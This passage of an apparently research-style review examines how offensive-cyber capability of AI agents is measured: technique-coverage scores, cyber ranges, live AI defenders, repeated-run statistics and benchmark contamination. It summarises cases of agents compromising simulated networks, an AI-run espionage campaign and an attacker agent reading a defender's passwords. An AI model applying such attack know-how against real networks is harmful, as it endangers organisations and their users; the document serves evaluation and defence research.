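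A coverage score indicates risk only when combined with other information. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend adding economic measures, which is sensible because a $50 attack and a $5,000 attack can have the same technique coverage.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own test also shows how hard it is to represent real attacks. It consists of 100 questions that an attacker might plausibly ask an AI assistant, none of which covers resource development, initial access or lateral movement. They calculate a percentage for each tactic by dividing the number of questions by the number of techniques, so two questions about the same technique count as much as two about different ones. The models they tested rarely refused but were only moderately accurate, and they consider the risk from this kind of assistance moderate. That judgement is about models from early 2025 or before, which answered questions and did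 not act on a network.

### Wide coverage and the attacker's objective

Breadth, the number of techniques an account used, is a weak sign of danger. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.27 between breadth and risk score. Squaring this gives about 0.07, so differences in breadth explain about 7% of the variation in risk scores.

The clearest example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the attacker behind an espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025. GTG-1002 compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and got the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques under 13 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffold let Claude Code run penetration-testing tools, interpret the results and choose the next step through many stages of an attack.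 ATT&CK has entries for most of the individual steps but none for connecting them.

Breadth may still matter for an AI agent despite these findings. The accounts belonged to people, and someone who asks Claude for help with two techniques may already know how to carry out the rest of the attack, whereas an agent working alone has to supply every technique itself. The risk score also isn't a record of successful attacks, so the correlation of 0.27 can't show how much breadth helps an attacker reach an objective.

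An agent with a higher coverage score should be more likely to have the techniques an attack requires. Suppose an attack can succeed only with three particular techniques from a list of 20. An agent that has mastered 10 of the 20 at random has all three about 11% of the time, and one that has mastered 15 has them about 40% of the time. But an agent that has mastered only the three necessary techniques always has what it needs, even though its coverage is only 15%. An agent with all three can still fail, because it must recognise when to use each one and carry the results of one step into the next.

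A high technique count can mean that an agent is struggling. When Opus 4.6 imitated APT29 on the enterprise range, it showed nearly twice as many techniques against the stronger defender as against the weaker one, but captured half as many machines. An agent that keeps getting blocked may try more techniques, which raises its count if testers include failed attempts. Testers who want to know whether an agent can reach an objective should measure that directly.

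#### Zero Energy

AISI did this with Zero Energy, its hardest range, and published the results in December 2026. Unlike The Last Ones, which has a prepared sequence of steps, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* cites another outlet's summary, according to which the review found no complete route to the objective.

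Help Net Security describes a simulated company with three separate Windows directories, one each for general business, administration and research. Its defenses include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and endpoint protection. Each model started on an attacking machine connected to the network, with no login details or internet access. Its only objective was to obtain the password hash of the research domain's administrator, which would give it control of the Windows machines in that domain.

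The table combines the success counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with the times and costs from Help Net Security.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short another run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so the headline's "five hours" is the best case. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

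The misconfigured router put the models in a position of "assumed compromise", as AISI calls it in a quote from Mathur, so the results don't show whether they could have got that far from outside the network. AISI plans to fix the fault and test one starting position outside the network and one inside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the fault probably doesn't explain the difference between the models.

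AISI used a single objective, so it could observe success directly instead of assuming that wide coverage leads to it. The disadvantage is that a model gets the same result whether it fails at the start or one step from the end. Partial scores are useful here, because a record of the access GPT-5.6 Sol gained along the way would show how close it came to the objective.

#### Recording new methods

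Help Net Security quotes AISI's report that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. The models drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and the internal workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

A technique checklist would miss most of this. A labeller would probably put the final step under credential access no matter how the model obtained the administrator's hash, so an agent that ran a standard password-extraction tool on an unprotected machine would get the same credit. MITRE's entries come mainly from reported attacks, so some new methods may not fit any technique. The labeller would then have to choose the closest entry, which hides what is new about the method, or omit the step, which lowers the more inventive agent's score.

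Testers could keep the checklist but record more about each verified step. Suppose an agent needs access to a protected server and finds that no documented method works. It runs six experiments to learn how the server checks incoming messages, then writes a small program based on the results. A useful record would include the access it gained, the closest technique (or "none"), whether the procedure had a published precedent, and the experiments and tools that led to it. Testers could then distinguish this agent from one that might get credit for the same technique by running a familiar tool.

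Testers will find it hard to show that a method is new, because the model may have learned it from an obscure conference talk in its training data. Switching off the internet doesn't remove that knowledge. Experts would have to search for earlier descriptions of the method and report how thoroughly they had looked. Without such a search, testers can say only that they did not provide the method.

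Guru and colleagues would like to extend ATT&CK with categories for autonomous decisions and for connecting several techniques, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. Such categories would help analysts describe real incidents. On a checklist, however, an agent that connected two techniques without help would get the same credit as one that connected 30. Counting the consecutive steps an agent completed without human intervention would be more informative.

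OpenAI considers one of its models to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Technique coverage is not one of the conditions, so an agent could cover every technique in ATT&CK with familiar procedures and still not reach the Critical level.

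### Cyber ranges and defended networks

Zero Energy was better protected than AISI's earlier ranges, but it had no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm from its automated endpoint protection or cut off a machine. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off because it didn't work well with the range's virtual machines. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The network was also small, without cloud services or real users.

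A security team might have changed the result, since the faster model's median successful run took more than 15 hours. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* against treating the results as evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team". AISI didn't test this, so the results don't show whether a model could.

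Many companies don't have such a team, though, and Haigh thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Help Net Security reports that he also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is evidence that attacks run largely by an AI agent can work on real networks, although people built the scaffold and directed the campaign. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra also succeeded against real software with no planted flaws. Ability on a range therefore carries over to some real targets, but a score from one range can't show how many or which.

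Agents may also get help in a range that they wouldn't get in a real network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a team of Opus 4.6 agents collected 19 of the 27 flags in a commercial practice lab, but the researchers could verify only 14 because the agents had looked up published solutions. In another experiment, the attacker and the defender worked from the same machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrators' passwords. The researchers moved later agents to separate machines. A score from either run would be weak evidence of how an agent would do against a company.

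#### Live AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* directly tests how much difference a defender makes. Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, and the defenders used either Opus 4.6 or the smaller alias2-mini. The researchers first used two networks from MHBench and gave the attacker an hour to collect flags. They placed a defending agent on one machine, one on every machine, or a single agent in control of all the machines.

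The researchers then used the enterprise and military ranges, where they counted captured machines. There the defender had a map of the network, administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start, while the attacker had to discover the network for itself. They ran most combinations only once.

The last column of the table divides the attacker's result with a defender by its best result without one.

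| Network | Defence | Without defender | With defender | Success that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MHBench network | Agent on one web server | 6 flags | 4 | 67% |
| Small MHBench network | Agents covering every machine | 6 flags | 0 | 0% |
| Large MHBench network | Agent on one machine | 20 flags | 18 to 21 | 90% to 105% |
| Large MHBench network | Agents covering every machine | 20 flags | 0 | 0% |
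| Enterprise range | Opus 4.6 | 11 machines | 6 | 55% |
| Enterprise range | alias2-mini | 11 machines | 11 | 100% |
| Military range | Opus 4.6 | 16 machines | 0 | 0% |
| Military range | alias2-mini | 16 machines | 0 | 0% |

According to the paper's summary, defenders "reduce attacker success to 0–55%". These percentages are the success that remained, not the size of the reduction. On the enterprise range, the attacker captured 6 machines instead of 11, which is 55% as many and a reduction of 45%. Alias Robotics' promotional account of the study, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, also gives 0% to 55% as what remained.

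The range of 0% to 55% holds only for the best defence on each network. The paper claims it for all scenarios, although its tables include defences that left the attacker with two-thirds or all of its success. The paper also compares this range with undefended success rates of 41% to 100%, which have a different denominator. The 41% is a share of all flags on eight MHBench networks, including those the attacker never reached. By the same standard, the 6 machines on the enterprise range would be 46% of the 13 the attacker discovered, not 55%.

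The paper's defence scores for the large MHBench network have a similar problem. Without a defender, the attacker missed 10 of the 30 flags. The attacker also missed 10 when the defending agent guarded a database that the attacker never reached. The paper reports a 33% success rate for the defender in that case, although the defender did not change the number of flags missed.

The complete successes on that network are no better evidence of skilful defence. The agents covering every machine stopped the attacker by blocking incoming connections so broadly that all the servers became unreachable. A real company would have lost access to its web servers and databases too. The researchers didn't measure damage to normal service, so their results don't distinguish this from a defence a company could accept.

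On the enterprise range, the Opus defender changed every password in the domain and blocked thousands of password guesses. But it did not change the default passwords on the monitoring tools, whose logs contained the defender's commands, including the new passwords. The attacker logged in to those tools, found an administrator's new password and copied the entire domain's password data.

The researchers report that the defender tripled the time to compromise, from 4 hours and 11 minutes to 12 hours and 9 minutes. But they also report that the attacker stole the domain's passwords at four and a half hours, so the defender didn't protect the domain for most of the extra time. The fall from 11 captured machines to 6 could be due to chance, since the attacker also captured only six in one of the two undefended sessions, partly because some workstations crashed.

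Time to detection alone would have ranked the alias2-mini and Opus defenders in the wrong order. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about 2 hours for Opus, but it didn't change the passwords that mattered, and four hours into the exercise it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker captured as many machines against it as with no defender.

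The military range provides the best example of a successful defence. The Opus defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. For the remaining six hours, the attacker tried to get around the blocks and failed.

A score of zero may not be due to the defender, as the alias2-mini result shows. That defender put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker still captured nothing, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated guesses. Alias Robotics apparently counts this run as a second success when it advertises total prevention in "multiple military-grade configurations".

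The comparison with the undefended military network is also uneven because the runs differed in length. The attacker took about 48 hours over several sessions to capture 16 machines there, while the two defended runs lasted less than 7 hours and less than 5 hours. In the first undefended session of about 4 hours, the attacker captured three firewalls. A fairer estimate of the defenders' effect over a few hours is therefore a drop from three captured machines to none.

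The study probably makes defence look easier than it would be against a careful intruder. The researchers told the attacker to be stealthy, but it scanned and guessed passwords so noisily that it set off plenty of alarms. The researchers acknowledge that this probably overstates how well the defenders detect attacks. The defenders also benefited from a head start and a full map of the network.

Despite these flaws, the experiments give good reason not to apply a score from an undefended range to a defended network. On the small MHBench network, the same attacker collected every flag when there was no defender and none when the defensive agents covered every machine. Testers could not have predicted the second result from the attacker's technique coverage in the undefended run. To learn how an agent would do against a working security team, testers need to run it against one, let the defenders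 act on alarms, and check that the network remains usable.

### Claims that a coverage score can support

In the table, "coverage score" means technique coverage with a separate validation signal for each success.

| Claim | Support from a coverage score | Additional evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carried out the listed techniques with the tested procedures on this range | Supports | None, if the signals are reliable |
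| One agent succeeded with more of the listed techniques than another | Supports, if the range, list, scaffold and budget were the same | Enough runs to rule out chance |
| The agent has command of a technique | Supports weakly | Several procedures against different targets |
| The agent behaves like a particular threat group | Supports weakly | Scores against other groups' profiles and for an agent without a role |
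| The agent can reach an attacker's objective | Supports weakly | End-to-end success |
| The agent can invent new attack methods | Does not support | A range without a planted route, and expert review of the methods |
| The agent could defeat an active security team | Does not support | Runs against live defenders on a network that stays usable |
| Criminals will use the agent and cause serious harm | Does not support | Data on costs, likely users, real misuse and victims |
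| An agent with a low score is safe | Does not support | Better scaffolds, larger budgets and runs that start at later phases |

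## Reproducing a score across runs, models and laboratories

Testers can check a coverage score in three ways, which differ in how much stays the same. They can repeat the test with the same model, scaffold and range. Another laboratory can reproduce the result by setting up the same test from the original materials. Or somebody can replicate it on a newly built range, which tests the same ability with different machines and weaknesses. (Researchers use the last two terms inconsistently, and some swap them.)

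Repetition shows how much of the score is due to chance. Reproduction shows whether the score depended on an undocumented detail of the first laboratory's setup, such as a leftover file. Replication shows whether the ability extends beyond one network. For example, an agent might score 80% in every laboratory that builds a range with an easily guessed administrator password, but only 20% on a range without that weakness.

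Several studies of attacking agents include repeated runs. AISI made ten attempts per model on The Last Ones, and Singer and colleagues ran their agents five times on each network. None of the studies discussed above includes a reproduction by a second laboratory. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reused scenarios from MHBench, but with newer models and a different time limit, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the original results. Balassone and colleagues came closest to a replication with a preliminary check on another scaffold and network, which gave similar precision for two group profiles.

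### One hundred runs per model

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) took repetition much further, running four older models 100 times each against a deliberately vulnerable server. The server had a web shop with a database flaw, a remote login with a weak password, and a file store that let in anonymous visitors and contained a list of credentials. In each run, the agent had 25 turns to break into all three. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 85 of its 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56, and qwen2.5-coder:14b, a small open model, in 25.

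Claude's result depends on how one treats interrupted runs. During Erdem's test of Claude, Anthropic's overloaded servers rejected 91 of 1,135 requests. The scaffold didn't retry them, and it ended any run in which such an error came after the first two turns, which cut short 39 runs. Erdem at first mistook the errors for safety refusals, and an earlier draft gave Claude a refusal rate of 42%, but he found no refusals when he went through the full logs.

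Claude succeeded in 61 of 100 runs and ranks well below Gemini if the 39 interrupted runs count as failures, but it succeeded in 61 of 61 and ranks first if they are excluded. Neither figure is quite fair, because some of the interrupted runs might have failed anyway. The best rule, set before the test starts, is to repeat every run interrupted by a fault on the provider's side. Erdem's software already did this when a run failed completely, but not when it broke off partway.

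The errors also became more frequent over the seven hours of testing. Claude broke into the web shop in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, so a ten-run test would have produced a different success rate depending on when it took place. Because Erdem tested the models one after another, the overload affected only Claude. If he had alternated between them, a problem on the test machine or the network would have affected all four alike, and a problem with one provider would have been easier to spot.

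Erdem built the server twice from the same configuration files. Claude and qwen attacked only the first copy, and Gemini and GPT-4o-mini attacked only the second. Running the same model against both could have been a small test of reproduction. Without that, the study can't show whether the copies were equally hard to attack.

### What testers need to fix and report

Most of the entries in this table correspond to a problem that has already affected a published study.

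| What to fix and report | Likely error if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Range image and reset procedure | Traces of earlier runs help or hinder the agent |
| Software and ATT&CK versions | An update changes the difficulty or the denominator, and the agent seems to have changed |
| Exact model version | Readers treat two versions with the same name as one model |
| Scaffold, including its memory limits | A difference between scaffolds looks like a difference between models |
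| Full prompts | The agent gets credit for planning steps that the prompt suggested |
| Sampling settings | A model set to answer more randomly looks less reliable |
| Token and time budgets | An agent that ran out of budget looks incapable |
| Safeguards and access level | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
| Validation signals | Two laboratories give the same name to different achievements |
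| Rule for aborted runs | A provider's fault counts against the agent, or failures disappear from the total |

A reset has to cover more than the target machines. Erdem renewed the server only once per batch, and the attacking machine kept the stored results of a database-attack tool, so 398 of the 400 runs began with some of the work already done. He estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds in one step and didn't change the number of turns. Alerts that accumulated in Microsoft's cloud disrupted Prinos and Brush's early trials more. Their later clean-up still required one manual step, because Microsoft offered no automatic way to release user accounts that Defender had contained.

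Version numbers don't capture every change to a security product either. Prinos and Brush switched off Defender's cloud-delivered protection because Microsoft updates it independently of the experimenters. New kinds of automatic block still appeared in the logs during their nine-day experiment. Testers who use such a product should report the dates of their runs and repeat an unchanged baseline attack at the beginning and end.

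Different versions of a model can also share a name. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, one of which completed The Last Ones three times and the other six. A table that listed both under one name would appear to give conflicting results for the same model.

#### An effect of the prompt that looked like an effect of memory

In Erdem's tests, Qwen tried to log in remotely with the credentials from the file store in 57% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49%, while Claude and Gemini never did. The paper's abstract links this difference to memory. Qwen could see the full record of its run, whereas the scaffold cut the record to roughly the last ten messages for models hosted by the large providers. But GPT-4o-mini had the same short record as Claude and Gemini, so memory can't be the whole explanation. Erdem concedes elsewhere that his design doesn't isolate the cause.

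The order of attack is at least as likely an explanation. The prompt listed the web shop first, then the remote login, and the file store last. Claude's successful runs usually followed that order, so it already had access to the remote login by the time it reached the file store. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini mostly started with the file store, where they found credentials they could still use. The prompt and the logs show that Claude and Gemini may have had no reason to reuse a password, but a reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that they couldn't.

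#### Settings, budgets and signals

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Erdem set it to 0.3 for three of the models but left it out of his requests to Claude, which therefore ran at Anthropic's default of 1.0. He discovered this only when he audited his code, and he warns that the same temperature may not have the same effect at two providers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds measurable variation between runs even at a temperature of zero, because both the test environment and the software that runs the model introduce randomness.

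Budgets can be just as hard to reconstruct. GPT-4o-mini hit Erdem's turn limit in 72 runs, and in 23 of them it had not yet broken into all three services. With more turns, its success rate might have been anywhere from 56% to 79%. Mamun and colleagues state that each run had a budget of 45,000 tokens, but one of their runs used 1.25 million. A figure caption describes the 45,000 as a limit per call to the model, which would explain the totals, but another laboratory would still have to guess how long to let the agent run.

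The choice of validation signal can reverse a ranking. Erdem recorded three signals for the file store: listing its files, downloading them and reading the credentials. Gemini listed the files in 85% of runs, downloaded them in 32% and read the credentials in 2%. For qwen, the figures were 79%, 77% and 60%. Gemini therefore scores slightly higher than qwen if listing the files counts as a break-in, but far lower if the agent must download them or read the credentials. Erdem's main score uses the listing, the weakest of the three signals.

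### How many runs are enough

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, but that doesn't establish a success rate of 100%. An exact 95% confidence interval shows which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with the result. When every run succeeds, its lower limit is the rate p at which an unbroken series of successes would have a probability of only 2.5%:

p¹² = 0.025

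p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

The interval therefore runs from about 74% to 100%. This treats the runs as independent, with the same chance of success each time.

The rule for aborted runs also affects the lower limit. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which gives a lower limit of about 72%. An infrastructure problem interrupted one other run, and counting it as a failure would make the result 11 of 12 and reduce the lower limit to about 62%.

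Ten attempts per model can be too few to tell two models apart. On The Last Ones, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the models were equally good and chance alone decided which of the 20 attempts produced the nine successes, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.37).

The result doesn't show that the models are equal either. The exact intervals are 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5, so the true difference could be very large in Mythos Preview's favour or smaller in GPT-5.5's. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, testers would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before the test. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost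 on Zero Energy, 42 runs would cost about $7,000. They would take more than 600 hours of machine time.

#### Common practice

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers about agents that carry out attacks. The papers describe 18 prototypes and their test environments. A table in the review gives the number of runs per model for 14 of the 18, and the median is five. Two of the studies ran each model once. (The text gives the range as one to six, but the table also includes a study with ten runs, and the text's average of 4.6 is correct only if that study is included.) Only half of the papers gave a time limit for runs, and the limits ranged from 10 minutes to 48 hours.

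Every paper reported success rates, but only six of the prototypes came with an analysis of partial progress. Happe and Cito recommend running each model at least five times, with a limit of at least 32 steps, and publishing success rates, token use, costs and an overview of failed commands. They also ask researchers to state settings such as temperature and to include a baseline from human testers or conventional tools, describing the tools' configuration in enough detail for others to rerun them.

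Most of this advice is sound, but the minimum of five runs comes from averages across the reviewed papers, not from a calculation of what five runs can show. An agent that succeeds in all five runs could have a true success rate of 48%, and one that fails all five could have a rate of 52%. Five runs are much better than one and can show that an agent is unreliable, but they can't rank two models unless the gap between them is very large.

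### Mean success, success at least once and the best run

The same runs can give very different scores depending on how testers combine them. If an agent succeeds with probability p in each independent run, then over k runs

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

The table applies these formulas to two agents over five runs.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
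|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 30% | 60% |
| At least one success in five runs | 83% | 99% |
| Success in all five runs | 0.2% | 8% |

Agent B succeeds twice as often as agent A, but "at least one success" makes them look similar. That measure suits an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. Mean success is more relevant if the first failed attempt alerts the defenders, and success every time matters to a company that wants to repeat the same emulation exercise each month. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends reporting the mean alongside "at least one success" as an optimistic bound and success every time as a pessimistic bound.

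In Singer and colleagues' results, Sonnet 4 with the planning layer succeeded in 37 of 40 networks (93%) if one successful run out of five is enough. If all five runs had to succeed, the figure would be 28 networks (70%).

Reporting the best run is more problematic, because the result depends on how many times the testers ran the agent. Suppose an agent completes three, five or seven of nine tasks in a run, each with equal probability. Its average is five tasks, or 56%. The best of three runs would average 70%, and the best of ten 77%. The reported scores of two identical agents could differ by seven points just because the testers ran one more often.

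Mamun and colleagues include only the best runs in their tables and call the figures "upper-bound performance". The label acknowledges the selection but is slightly too strong, since another run could have scored higher. They don't say how many runs each combination of model, scenario and mode had, so readers can't tell how much the selection raised the scores or whether every model had the same number of attempts. The effect may be large, because they mention runs that completed none of 20 tasks, both when the agent planned for itself and when it worked autonomously, and no such run appears in the tables.

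Publishing every run's score would fix this, and papers could still report the best run next to the mean as evidence of what the agent can do when things go well. The logs that Mamun and colleagues released may allow someone to compare the two.

#### A stable average over unstable tasks

An agent's overall score can stay nearly the same across repeated runs even when the test cases it passes change. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tested one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9. But of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and passed the other 16 in only some of the runs. The developers had chosen a mid-range model to expose such variation, so a stronger or weaker one might give steadier results.

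Attack benchmarks probably have the same problem as coding tests, although we can't tell from coding tests how severe it is. An agent might cover about 60% of a list of techniques in every run, but not the same techniques each time. A defender who wants to know which techniques to prepare for needs the success rate for each one, which takes many more runs to estimate than the overall average does.

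### Steps within one run

Ten attempts at a 32-step attack produce 320 step results, but the results within each attempt are not independent, because an early failure can keep an agent from reaching the later steps. Treating them as a sample of 320 would count a single piece of bad luck as many separate failures and make the confidence interval much too narrow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* finds that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then develop into quite different solutions, which makes the later steps depend even more on the early ones.

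Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the results within a run are no more alike than results from different runs, and 1 if they are all the same. If each run has m results,

effective sample size = number of results / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Erdem's data for Claude are an extreme case. Each of the 100 runs has one result for each of three services, giving 300 results. Claude broke into all three services in 61 runs and into none in 31, so only eight runs had a mixed outcome. The published counts imply a ρ of about 0.89 and an effective sample size of about 108, so the 300 results contain hardly more information than one result per run would. For qwen, which often broke into one or two services and then declared the attack finished, the same calculation gives an effective sample size of about 170.

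The simplest remedy is to calculate one coverage score per run and base the interval on the variation between those scores. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes the intraclass correlation for a related purpose, to describe how stable an agent's results are across repeated attempts at the same tasks.

A hundred runs on Zero Energy would all depend on the same passwords, software and router, so they would give a precise success rate for that range but little information about other networks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore carries uncertainty through several levels, from repeated attempts to tasks and scenarios. Testers need a second range to replicate a result rather than repeat it, and once they have a reasonable estimate for one range, they usually learn more from building a second than from more runs on the first.

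### Open and closed models on 54 targets

A comparison presented at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in 2026 shows how these issues affect a ranking. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar, of the security company ProjectDiscovery, had open and closed models attack vulnerable websites with a minimal prompt, no source code and no hints. He started with 60 targets and discarded six that were broken.

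A target counts as solved by a group if any model in the group solved it. By this measure, the four open-weight models solved 52 of the remaining 54 targets, and the closed models solved 48. The closed models were all from Anthropic, and none was newer than Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3, the strongest open model, solved 45 alone, and the other three solved seven that it missed.

Pooled coverage rises with the number of models in the group, just as success in at least one run rises with the number of runs. It rises faster if the models have different strengths. The open models came from three developers and the closed ones from a single company, so the open group may have benefited from more variety. The pooled figures help estimate what an attacker with access to every model in a group could do, but they don't show that a typical open model is better than a typical closed one.

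The gap is also small enough to be chance. Both groups faced the same targets, so the test should compare the number that only the open group solved with the number that only the closed group solved. The first number is four higher than the second, which can be at most two because the open group missed only two targets. An exact test gives a p-value between 0.13 and 0.29, depending on the second number.

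Even this test doesn't account for variation between runs. Koyalwar's written account has no figures for repeated runs of the same model on the same target, but he reports that changes to his own scaffold moved the result by more than four targets. He rightly concludes that he can't measure a difference between the groups, which doesn't show that they are equal. Underhill (2026) is less careful, listing as a main finding in the trade-press report *BSides 2026* that open models did nearly as well as closed ones.

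Repeated runs would also help with a question Koyalwar leaves open. In many failures, the model had identified the right weakness but didn't exploit it, either because it couldn't or because it could but failed in that attempt. His two methods of separating these cases disagree by a factor of about five. A model that fails ten times out of ten on a target probably can't exploit the weakness, at least with that scaffold and budget, while one that succeeds on the third attempt clearly can.

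Cost was no obstacle to repeating the runs here. Attempting all 54 targets cost well under a dollar with the cheapest model, $24.09 with Kimi K3 and $36.64 with the most expensive open model. Ten full repetitions with Kimi K3 would have cost about $240. Costs varied about a hundredfold across the models, and open models weren't consistently cheaper than closed ones. A comparison with a fixed dollar budget could therefore rank the models differently from one with a fixed number of attempts.

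Access was a more serious obstacle. Anthropic's newer Mythos and Fable models refused the work, even after Koyalwar went through the company's verification process for security researchers. AISI can test such models with their safeguards switched off, but most outsiders can't, so they couldn't reproduce AISI's results even with a perfect copy of the range. Reproducing a score for the most capable models currently depends on whether their developers will give a second laboratory the same access as the first.

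### Publishing a range without spoiling it

Another laboratory can reproduce a result most easily if the testers publish the whole range, with its machines, weaknesses and intended route. But published material can end up in the training data of later models. A model might then have learned the location of the administrator's password in training, so its score would no longer show whether it can find one. Happe and Cito expect this to happen eventually to every public test environment.

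Some researchers try to avoid testing models on vulnerabilities they saw in training by using only those published after a model's training data ends. Happe and Cito point out that details of a flaw may circulate before its official publication. The rule also excludes older techniques, which matter because company networks often contain old software. The cutoff has to be reset for every new model, so the test keeps changing and scores from different years are hard to compare.

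Keeping a range private gives better protection. In 3CB, for example, 11 of the 15 tasks are public and four are private. If a later model did much better on the public tasks, that would suggest memorisation, although four private tasks are too few for a firm conclusion and may simply be harder. But outsiders have to trust the testers of a private range, and couldn't have known about a fault like Zero Energy's misconfigured router unless AISI had disclosed it. Testers can reduce this problem by sharing the range with a second laboratory that agrees not to publish it. Privacy is also never complete if the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer may be able to see everything the agent reads.

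Happe and Cito suggest randomising details, so that each copy of the range has different user names, machine names, passwords and file paths. This stops a model from using a remembered password but not from following a remembered route. If a model has learned from a published solution that an administrator's password is in a backup script on the second server, that still helps it greatly after the script and server are renamed. Koyalwar's targets generated a new flag each time, and he argues that the models were therefore solving the challenges rather than recalling them. New flags rule out a remembered answer, but a model could still have remembered a method. Generating the network's layout and weaknesses by algorithm, as Singer and colleagues did for 30 of their networks, offers more protection. The generated networks may differ in difficulty, so testers need to give every model the same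 set and record the random seeds that produced it.

Happe and Cito also recommend canaries, distinctive strings placed in the range and its documentation. If a model can complete a canary from memory, its training data very probably included the material. Canaries detect contamination but don't prevent it, and a model may fail to complete one even if it was trained on the material.

Released logs let others check a score without running anything. Erdem published all 400 of his logs, along with his code and the files for building the server, and a review of the logs showed that a supposed refusal rate of 42% was actually zero. Outsiders can also use logs to apply a different validation signal, correct labels or count aborted runs differently. Mamun and colleagues released theirs to allow "full reexamination and reproducibility", but logs alone allow only re-examination, because they don't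 show whether a new run would turn out the same way. Logs can also contaminate a range as thoroughly as a published solution, since the log of a successful run contains a solution.

These remedies work best in combination. Testers could publish the program that generates their networks, along with one complete example and its logs, so that anybody can inspect the method and reproduce a result. They could keep other networks from the same program private, use those for the main scores and have a second laboratory run them as well. A large gap between the public and private scores would suggest contamination, provided that the networks were equally difficult before the example was published. Testers can check this by running a few models on all the networks before publication.
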